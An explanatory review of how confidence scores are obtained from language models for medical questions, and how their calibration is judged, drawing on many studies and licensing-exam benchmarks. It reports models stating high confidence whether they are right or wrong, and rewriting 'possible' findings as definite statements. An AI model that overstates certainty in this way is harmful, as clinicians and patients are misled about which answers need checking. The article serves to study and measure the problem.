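# Eliciting Confidence from Language Models to Reduce Overconfidence in Ambiguous and Novel Medical Cases

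## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Clinicians and patients now put medical questions to such models, and the answers sound equally assured whether they are right or wrong. Confidence elicitation is any procedure for obtaining from a model a number that indicates how likely its answer is to be right. A hospital could use this number to decide when the model should withhold an answer (abstention) or pass the case to a clinician (deferral). Both uses require the number to reflect how likely the answer actually is to be right, which is hard to check, especially in cases that are ambiguous or unlike anything in the model's training text.

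### From tokens to a number

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. Software picks one and appends it, and the model computes again. Suppose the text so far is a patient's history followed by "The most likely diagnosis is", and the model gives 55% to the token that starts "appendicitis" and 40% to the one that starts "gastroenteritis". If the software picks appendicitis, the sentence reads exactly as it would have at 99%, so a reader cannot tell that gastroenteritis was a close second. Models do sometimes write "possibly" or "I am not certain", but those words are chosen the same way, and the procedure itself does not tie them to the odds of an error.

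Models also often drop hedging words when they rewrite text. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked phrases such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 clinical documents and had three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) rewrite the documents as handoff summaries or plain-language versions for patients. Of the findings that remained in the rewritten text, 38% to 45% appeared as definite statements without the qualifying phrase. BERTScore, a common automatic measure of text similarity, stayed at about 82%, so a routine quality check would have missed the change. Explicitly instructing the models to keep the hedges helped, but the best combination of model and task still preserved the original level of doubt only 63% of the time. These figures don't measure only lost doubt, because over a third of the marked phrases were plain denials ("no evidence of"),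 and the doubt was the clinician's, not the model's. Still, if a model drops a "possible" that is written in the source, a reader has little reason to expect its prose to show doubt that exists only as a probability inside the model.

So the number has to come from somewhere other than the tone of the answer. There are three sources:

- Stated confidence: the number or phrase a model writes when a user asks how sure it is.
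- Answer probability: the probability the model assigns internally to the token or string that encodes its answer.
- Agreement score: the share of repeated answers to one question that agree in meaning.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of obtaining a confidence score in medical consultations. Eleven used only the model's text output, and the other sixteen required access to its internals, which commercial developers often withhold.

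Answer probability sounds like exactly the quantity a clinician wants, but it needs some care. The model's probability for a whole string is a product, one factor per token:

p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

As Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point out, this is the probability of a string and not of the decision that the string encodes. "Appendicitis", "acute appendicitis" and "an inflamed appendix" are one diagnosis in three strings, and the probability splits among them. Longer strings also score lower simply because they have more factors. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the trouble, since the answer is a single letter. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, take the model's raw score ℓ for each option letter and rescale the scores so that they add up to one:

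pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The answer probability is then p for the letter the model picked. It is a probability among the listed options only, which matters when the right answer is not listed.

### Calibration and discrimination

Three imaginary models answer the same ten cases, and each gets seven right. Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer. Model B gives 95% to six answers, all of them right, and 40% to the other four, one of which is right. Model C gives 70% to every answer. All three have the same accuracy, but a clinician would want only Model B, because only its scores help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

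Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: out of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Model C meets this condition exactly. Model A is overconfident, meaning its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Underconfidence is the reverse. Tang and Chen note that overconfidence lets errors through with too little scrutiny, while underconfidence sends people cases the machine could have handled.

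The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Model A has one occupied bin, so its ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Model B has two, so its ECE is 0.6 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.40| = 0.09. Model C has an ECE of 0.

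ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) observes. A model that attached 50% confidence to each of these ten answers would also score 0.20, but it would be underconfident, whereas Model A is overconfident. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning underestimates the true error, sometimes severely. For example, if all ten of Model B's answers go in one bin, average confidence is 73% and accuracy is 70%, so the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.03. This happens because underconfidence in the high-confidence answers cancels overconfidence in the low-confidence ones.

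Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Its standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which comes from the study of diagnostic tests. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Replace "diseased" with "right" and "healthy" with "wrong", and count ties as half:

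AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. For Model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 18 pairs and the other three are ties, which count as half each, so the AUROC is 19.5 / 21, or about 0.93. For Models A and C, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If Model B had given 99% and 98% where it gave 95% and 40%, its AUROC would stay the same, but its ECE would rise to about 0.30. The new scores would mislead a reader who takes 98% at face value, though someone with a set of graded cases could correct them by rescaling, since their order is intact. Rescaling can't help Model C in the same way, because it gives every answer 70% and the rescaled scores would still all be equal.

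A third measure responds to both properties. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned with weather forecasts. The modern form of the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a model gets the lowest average score by reporting its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.70 scores 0.21 on average, while an exaggerated confidence of 0.90 scores 0.25. These are also the scores of Models C and A, respectively.

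| | Confidence given | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Wrong answers at 80% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Model B | 95% on six, 40% on four | 0.09 | 0.086 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Model C | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Brier score combines a starting figure set by the model's accuracy, an addition for miscalibration, and a subtraction for how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. All three models are right 70% of the time, so they start from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Miscalibration adds 0.04 for Model A and about 0.01 for Model B, while separation subtracts nothing for Model A and 0.135 for Model B. Because the starting figure depends on accuracy, Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty do not compare well. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer 95% confidence scores 0.0475,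 better than Model B, even though its confidence does not help identify its mistakes.

The last column of the table counts confident errors, which are wrong answers given with confidence above a threshold, here 80%. These are the errors most likely to reach a patient without anyone checking them. The count depends heavily on the threshold. At 60%, Model C would have three confident errors.

If a clinician has time to review four of the ten cases, they can catch all three of Model B's errors by choosing the four cases scored at 40%. Model C scores every case at 70%, so the clinician would have to choose at random, and on average would catch 1.2 errors and miss 1.8. Model C is perfectly calibrated on these ten cases, but its scores are useless for choosing which ones to review. On a ward where it got four in ten cases right, the same constant 70% would give an ECE of 0.30. Calibration depends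 on the cases as well as the model, so good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of good calibration on patients who do not resemble the ones in those questions.

### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

Low confidence can have different causes. One is ambiguity, where the available evidence supports more than one answer and experts may disagree. Ren and colleagues use the example of a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, which fit both appendicitis and gastroenteritis. More evidence about the patient, rather than more reading about either disease, will settle the question: watery diarrhea since yesterday, and a wife and daughter who fell ill after the same restaurant lunch. In their illustration of how this goes wrong, the model is 98% confident in appendicitis and then, once the diarrhea is mentioned, 95% confident in a urinary tract infection.

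A novel case is one unlike those in the model's training text, or one that departs from the textbook pattern it resembles. For example, a model whose training text ended in 2019 would have no name for the disease of a patient who, in the spring of 2020, had a fever, a dry cough and no sense of smell. A longer history would only describe the unknown disease in more detail, whereas a short article about the new coronavirus would help the model identify it. A more ordinary example, of the second kind, is an older patient with diabetes who has a heart attack with nausea and breathlessness but no chest pain. Heart attacks are common, but most descriptions of them start with chest pain.

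Statisticians call the uncertainty in an ambiguous case aleatoric, because it comes from the data, and the uncertainty in a novel case epistemic, because it comes from gaps in what the model has learned. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives niche technical knowledge and events after training as examples of epistemic uncertainty, and notes that they can lead to overconfident wrong answers. A model may therefore give a high confidence score in a novel case. The paper also criticizes the two-way split as too crude for language models. In medicine, both kinds of uncertainty can occur in the same patient, such as one with a rare disease and a chart that contains little information.

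Some experimental evidence supports treating unclear questions and missing knowledge differently, though it comes from general-knowledge questions and models from 2023 and 2024. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question, kept the questions whose answers varied, and had a second model attribute the variation to an unclear question, missing knowledge, or both. They then clarified the questions and sampled again. For Llama 3 8B on a set of deliberately ambiguous questions, variation fell by 37% where it had been attributed to the question and by 24% where it had been attributed to missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5 on school science questions, the reductions were nearly equal (28% and 24%), so the attribution was rough.

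GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult physics questions rose from 30% to 72% when the researchers added a retrieved passage on the concept it lacked. They did not try the same passages on ambiguous questions, so the experiment does not show that added knowledge helps only where knowledge is missing.

A reviewer who sees only a confidence score of 40% cannot tell whether the case is ambiguous or novel, because each source of confidence measures how the model's probability spreads over answers, not why it spreads. If the case is ambiguous, the reviewer should ask the patient another question or order a scan. If it is novel, the reviewer should consult a specialist or search the literature, and taking more history would waste time.

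An uncertainty score reveals little about why a model is uncertain. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested how well each of six uncertainty scores for Llama 3.1 8B, used alone, separated ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbigQA, a set built around ambiguous questions, every score had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55, barely better than chance. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations reached 0.71 and 0.73, so the model contains some information about ambiguity that a single score leaves out.

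The same mixing makes the score a poor warning of error. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that error rates rose steeply with uncertainty on clear questions, but were similar at low and high uncertainty on ambiguous ones. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that scores based on agreement are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when there is no ambiguity. The finding about error rates carries over only partly to medicine, because the grading accepted any of several valid answers to an ambiguous question, so a model could be uncertain between two answers and be right with either. A patient with stomach pain usually has only one of the two diseases, and the wrong choice may mean an unnecessary operation.

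### The exam questions behind most of the numbers

Two sets of exam questions recur throughout research on medical confidence. One is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* and compiled from medical board examinations and mock tests. Its English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, 1,273 of them reserved for testing. A typical question describes a patient at length, such as a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. It mentions his recent unprotected sex on a trip to Cancún, his diabetes, his vital signs, white cells in his urine and a negative culture, then asks for the most likely cause, which is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. Each English question has one right option and three wrong ones, because the researchers randomly deleted a surplus wrong option. The best system in 2020 answered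 36.7% correctly, and current models score far higher.

MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger than MedQA, with 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects, taken from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice tests. Its questions are shorter, averaging about 13 tokens against about 117 in MedQA. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) describes them as more focused on knowledge and less on problem-solving than the US licensing questions. The best baseline in 2022 answered 47% correctly, while GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% correctly on a sample of 500 questions in the study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical tests, still includes MedMCQA.

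Both sets make grading easy by removing much of what makes clinical confidence hard. Doctors aren't given four diagnoses to choose from. An option list narrows the possibilities, gives a blind guess a 25% chance of being right, and lets a model find the answer by elimination. For this reason, Ren and colleagues deleted the options from MedQA and required the model to name a diagnosis itself.

The histories are also complete. The record of the man with urinary pain already includes his travel, sexual history and laboratory results, which someone in a clinic would have had to think to ask for. To study this, Ren and colleagues released each case in stages, from a single sentence up to the full record, and checked whether confidence rose along with accuracy.

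Every question also has a correct option. Tahermazandarani and colleagues call this a closed-world assumption, and it means that a model never gets credit for recognizing that it cannot answer. Pal and colleagues deliberately built this into MedMCQA by dropping every question with no best answer when they cleaned the data. That is sensible for an exam, but it removes many of the ambiguous cases. Novel cases are probably scarce too, since both sets have been freely available online for years and newer models may well have been trained on the questions.

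## Asking six models for a number in twenty specialties

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, did this with six commercial models, using MedMCQA, a dataset of Indian medical entrance-exam questions. They gave each model 2,000 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of 20 specialties, for 12,000 answers in all.

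The researchers prompted the model twice for each question. The first prompt told the model it was an experienced physician and asked for an explanation and the letter of the correct option. The second repeated the question with the model's answer and told the model to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"). The researchers divided this score by 100, treated it as a probability, computed ECE for each specialty, and averaged the results over all 20.

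| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if the model had given every answer 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

The last column, calculated here for comparison, shows the ECE each model would have if it gave every answer 100% confidence, which equals its error rate. Gemini 2.5 had the second-best accuracy but the fifth-best calibration, and its ECE was almost identical to the value in that column. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, although GPT-5 and Gemini were more accurate.

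Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 in dermatology (which MedMCQA calls "Skin") to 0.141 in social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was highest in dermatology and lowest in preventive medicine. We would expect this pattern if the models gave similarly high confidence scores in every specialty while their accuracy varied. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be better represented in training data and that preventive medicine may have less clear-cut answers. They tested neither explanation and did not control for difficulty, so the preventive medicine questions may have been harder without the models lowering their confidence to match.

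### How far the figures can be trusted

The second prompt calls the score uncertainty, but higher numbers on its scale mean more certainty. A model following the word "uncertainty" literally would give a low number to a confident answer. Most scores must have followed the labels at the two ends of the scale, because with accuracy near 90%, reversing all the scores would have raised ECE to around 0.8. Occasional reversals would go unnoticed, though. The labels also describe degrees of certainty rather than probabilities, so a score of 70 could mean "fairly sure" rather than a 70% chance of being right. Boie and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may use the scale differently, so part of the gap between Claude and Gemini may reflect how they express confidence.

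Sample size is a bigger problem for the comparison of specialties. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, with 95% confidence on 50 of them, 85% on 30 and 75% on 20. Its measured ECE would still average about 0.04, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. The best specialty's ECE was also about 0.04. Averaging over six models does not remove this effect, because opposite deviations don't cancel out and all six models answered the same questions. Reducing it to 0.01 would take nearly 2,000 questions per specialty. MedMCQA has enough questions in total, though perhaps not in every subject.

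With 100 questions per specialty and a true accuracy around 90%, chance alone would also make a model's accuracy vary between specialties, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The observed figure was 3.3 for Gemini 2.5, little more than chance would produce, and 6.5 for GPT-4o, which suggests real differences between specialties. Picking the best and worst of 20 specialties also widens the gap. Some specialties probably are worse calibrated than others, but the factor of three is a poor estimate of how much worse.

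Every model in the table would have had a lower ECE if it had given its average accuracy as its confidence after every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy averaged 88.6% across specialties, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so a constant score of 88.6 would have given it an ECE of at most 0.047 instead of 0.060. The same calculation favors a constant score for the other five models. But a constant score, like the 70% from the imaginary Model C, cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones, so the ranking by ECE does not show which model would be best at flagging its own mistakes.

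Boie and colleagues also draw a conclusion about safety that does not follow. They write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations "at a rate of at least one in ten decisions". Three imaginary models, each answering 100 questions, show why it does not:

- One gives every answer 90% and gets all 100 right. Its ECE is 0.10 and it makes no errors.
- One gives every answer 100% and gets 90 right. Its ECE is 0.10 and it makes 10 confident errors.
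- One gives every answer 60% and gets 50 right. Its ECE is 0.10 and it makes 50 errors, none of them with confidence of 80% or more.

If a model is nearly always confident, its error rate is a better guide to how often it is confidently wrong. Gemini 2.5 got 9.6% of the questions wrong, so if it gave nearly all its answers confidence scores close to 100, about one answer in ten was a confident error. GPT-5 got 8.9% wrong, so its confident errors could not have reached one in ten over the whole sample, whatever score counts as confident.

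### The same request to models of 2023 and 2024

Two earlier studies did test whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and found that it hardly did. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 questions from specialty licensing exams, plus two rephrasings of each, for 1,965 in all. Average confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The widest gaps, for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were between 5 and 6 points. The small model Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong. Weaker models tended to state higher confidence. Qwen2-7B, for example, got 46% of answers right with an average confidence of about 76%.

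*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 models on 300 questions from a self-assessment exam for gastroenterologists and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best AUROC, 0.626. The larger o1-preview had the lowest ECE (0.100) and the highest accuracy (82%), but its AUROC was only 0.576. As questions became harder for human test-takers, the best- and worst-calibrated models became less accurate, but their confidence stayed roughly level. A compressed version of Llama 3 8B got 30% of the questions right and rated its confidence at 8.65 out of 10.

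Both studies tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both models answered 74% of the questions correctly in each. In the gastroenterology study by Naderi and colleagues, their confidence averaged 8.9 and 8.6 out of 10, well above their accuracy. In the study by Omar and colleagues, it averaged 63% and 70%, below their accuracy. The questions differed, but the response format probably explains much of the change. Naderi and colleagues asked for one number, whereas Omar and colleagues required a percentage for each of the four options, adding up to 100, so any confidence assigned to another option reduced the confidence left for the chosen one.

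### Prompts meant to improve the number

If the format matters this much, a better prompt might produce a better score. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) compared several prompts. The simplest asked the model to answer the question and state its confidence. Most of the stated confidence levels were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, which the researchers suggest may imitate how people talk about confidence. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, professional law and business ethics. Each cell lists accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

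| Prompt | School mathematics | Professional law | Business ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 28%, 0.66, 0.65 | 46%, 0.44, 0.50 | 67%, 0.23, 0.55 |
| Reasoning first | 80%, 0.10, 0.55 | 52%, 0.37, 0.49 | 61%, 0.30, 0.56 |
| Confidence in each step | 76%, 0.22, 0.60 | 50%, 0.27, 0.49 | 62%, 0.27, 0.60 |
| Several candidate answers | 23%, 0.20, 0.59 | 42%, 0.17, 0.59 | 67%, 0.12, 0.73 |

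With **reasoning first**, the model works through the problem step by step, then gives its answer and confidence. In mathematics this cut ECE from 0.66 to 0.10 because accuracy rose to match confidence, which stayed between 80% and 100%. AUROC fell. On the same questions, GPT-4 gave 100% confidence to every answer and got 93.6% right, so its ECE was just 0.064 even though its confidence could not flag an error. In business ethics, where reasoning lowered accuracy, ECE rose. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, likewise found no noticeable benefit from reasoning on general-knowledge and science questions.

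**Confidence in each step.** The model splits its reasoning into steps and rates each one, and the researchers multiply the ratings:

C = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Multiplying the ratings for five steps at 95% each gives 0.77, and ten steps give 0.60. This makes sense if every step has to be right and the ratings are independent, but a model can lower its score by splitting the same argument into more steps. Compared with reasoning alone, this prompt lowered ECE in law and business ethics and raised it in mathematics. Accuracy stayed about the same or dropped. In law, AUROC remained at 0.49, so the lower scores were no better at identifying mistakes.

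In another format, the model lists several candidate answers and gives each a probability. The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. Tian and colleagues tested it on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. How well its confidence picked out the right answers, measured by accuracy at different levels of coverage, changed little (0.744, 0.766 and 0.763). Xiong and colleagues found a clearer improvement in this respect in business ethics, where AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with accuracy unchanged. In law and mathematics, accuracy was slightly lower than with the plain prompt. The format may also appeal to doctors because the list resembles a differential diagnosis and shows which alternatives the model considered.

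Calibration also depends on when the model is asked for its probability. Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's ECE on general-knowledge questions was 0.068 when it gave its answer and probability in one reply, but 0.131 when they asked for the probability in a second message, as Boie and colleagues later did. When they asked for two guesses, the difference almost disappeared (0.050 and 0.047). A model's score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how it would score with another.

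**Estimating before answering.** Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model sees ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly. It then answers them in a separate prompt. On chemistry questions written by experts, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.485 to 0.161, while accuracy hardly changed (35% and 38%). On physics questions of the same level, ECE fell from 0.434 to 0.211.

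The method did worse on easy material. Llama 3 70B answered 90% of college biology questions correctly under both methods, but its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171. Xu and colleagues report a 58% reduction in average ECE for GPT-4o, but their subject-by-subject figures match that reduction to Claude 3 Sonnet and show about 43% for GPT-4o. A bigger problem for clinical use is that the model produces one number for ten questions. An estimate of six correct answers for ten patients doesn't identify the four who need a doctor's attention. The estimate could help a hospital decide whether to use the model for a type of case.

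**A full distribution over diagnoses.** Dani and colleagues applied this approach to epilepsy, where the way a seizure looks gives clues to where in the brain it starts. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), eight models read 1,269 short descriptions of seizure symptoms and assigned a likelihood to each of seven brain regions. The researchers did not ask how sure the models were. They computed confidence from how concentrated the seven likelihoods were, using Shannon entropy:

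H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and confidence = 1 − H / log₂ 7

If a model spreads its likelihood evenly over the seven regions, confidence is 0. If it puts all of it on the temporal lobe, confidence is 1. If it splits it evenly between the temporal and frontal lobes, giving each a 50% chance, confidence is 0.64. Confidence here measures how concentrated the likelihood is, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of being right.

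Compared with the bare instruction, five worked examples raised average confidence by 13.75%, examples with an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%, and taking the most typical of five reasoned replies raised it by 35.25%. Accuracy also improved somewhat. The median gain in F1, a score that combines missed and false assignments, was 6.5 points with worked examples, 9.5 with the specialist's reasoning and 10.0 with five replies. Brier scores improved too, so the added confidence was at least partly justified. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4, which was already the best of them without help, gained only about one point from the five replies.

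The role a prompt assigns can also change the confidence score. Xu and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, though accuracy was similar. When Dani and colleagues told GPT-4 in the epilepsy study that it was an expert epileptologist, its performance rose by about 14% and its confidence by about 9%. Xiong and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 to be "confident" or "cautious" made almost no difference. Boie and colleagues' prompts assigned the role of an experienced physician, which may therefore have raised the scores they collected, but it is hard to guess by how much.

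### Results on newer models

Stated confidence has become much better at separating right from wrong answers on at least some medical exams. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested models on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models rated their certainty from 1 to 100 in response to a follow-up prompt. GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.90 and an ECE of 0.030 to 0.075, depending on the prompt and the amount of reasoning allowed. The study also included three Claude 4.5 models. Of the 12 combinations of model and settings tested in total, 10 were underconfident on balance.

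An AUROC near 0.9 is a large improvement on the 0.6 in the gastroenterology study, though the questions are different. It also rests on few mistakes, because GPT-5.2 answered about 94% of the questions correctly, which leaves roughly 50 wrong answers in each run. García-Hidalgo and colleagues ran each combination only once. All 12 combinations were right on 81% of the questions that the researchers could compare, so most of the exam did little to test whether the models report lower confidence when they are wrong.

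Outside medicine, newer models' Brier scores differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of them can be answered only by someone who was there, such as a question about the color of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation, scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. More reasoning improved GPT-5's score somewhat, from 0.141 at low effort to about 0.12 at the two higher settings.

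The best models in that test were somewhat underconfident on the unanswerable questions, which is encouraging for novel cases. But those questions are plainly unanswerable, whereas an unusual patient may look like an ordinary one. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models on questions that required them to search through evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely.

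The old pattern also persists when a model interprets medical images. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, published in August 2026, Gemini read heart tracings for signs of a blocked artery. Its confidence averaged 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's averages were lower, at 75.1% and 72.7%, but nearly as close together. A doctor would learn almost nothing from either model's confidence about whether to check its reading.

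A hospital with access to a model's internals can read the probability the model assigns to an answer instead of relying on the confidence it states. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was generally better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten repeated answers. But in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) read the probabilities directly on medical exam questions, and these had better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model they tried.

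## Reading the probability of the answer on licensing questions

On a multiple-choice question, a model's whole answer can be a single letter, so its probability is easy to read. Just before the letter, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Software can take the scores for A, B, C and D and convert them with the softmax formula given earlier: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of the four results. Here is the calculation with made-up scores:

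| Option | Raw score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 20.1 | 4% |
| B | 4.0 | 54.6 | 11% |
| C | 6.0 | 403.4 | 84% |
| D | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1% |

The model answers C, with an answer probability of 84%. Nobody has to ask it how sure it is.

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac and colleagues compared the probability of the answer letter with the model's stated confidence on about 2,500 MedQA questions in the style of the US licensing exam (the paper gives both 2,487 and 2,522 as the count). They asked nine models to reply with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and took the letter's probability from the same reply. They did not rescale this probability over the answer options, so it is the letter's share among all possible tokens.

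Stated confidence hardly varied. The median ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and all nine models consistently stated confidence above 80 whether they were right or wrong. Answer probabilities were high too, with medians from 93% to 100%, but they dropped more often when the answer was wrong. The last two columns show accuracy above and below the answer probability that best separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones.

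| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability | Right above cut-off | Right below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
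| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for answer probability, but the gap is wide either way.

Suppose GPT-4o answers 1,000 such questions and gets 890 right. At the rates Bentegeac and colleagues measured, a reviewer who checks every answer below the best cut-off for answer probability would read 283 answers and find 96 of the 110 errors. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, the reviewer would read 384 answers and find 81 of the errors.

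Both results somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same questions they used to test it. GPT-4o's best cut-off for answer probability also rounds to 100%, so even an answer at 97% would be sent for review. Its Brier score was 0.09, hardly better than the 0.098 it would have had by giving every answer a confidence of 89%. Answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be correct, but the probabilities themselves were too high.

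Answer probability was least useful on licensing questions from mainland China, which the models probably knew the least about. Its AUROC on these questions was 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suspect that small models saw too little Chinese text in training.

### Newer models on the Spanish residency exam

All nine of those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues tested four open models from 2025 on the MIR, the exam used to assign Spanish doctors to specialty training posts. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training. They answered 1,552 questions from eight years of exams, and the researchers rescaled the probabilities over the four options, as in the example above.

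The newer models were still badly overconfident. Their mean answer probability was between 91% and 99%, but their accuracy was only between 62% and 76%, and their ECE was between 0.21 and 0.29. When a model gave its answer a probability below 90%, it was usually right less than half the time. The probabilities were again much better for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct than for estimating accuracy. AUROC was 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for Qwen3-8B.

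Memorized questions probably don't explain this. Candidates sat the most recent exam in January 2026, after all four models were released, and the models did slightly better on it than on the older exams. AUROC on that exam was between 0.81 and 0.87, though it had only 194 usable questions.

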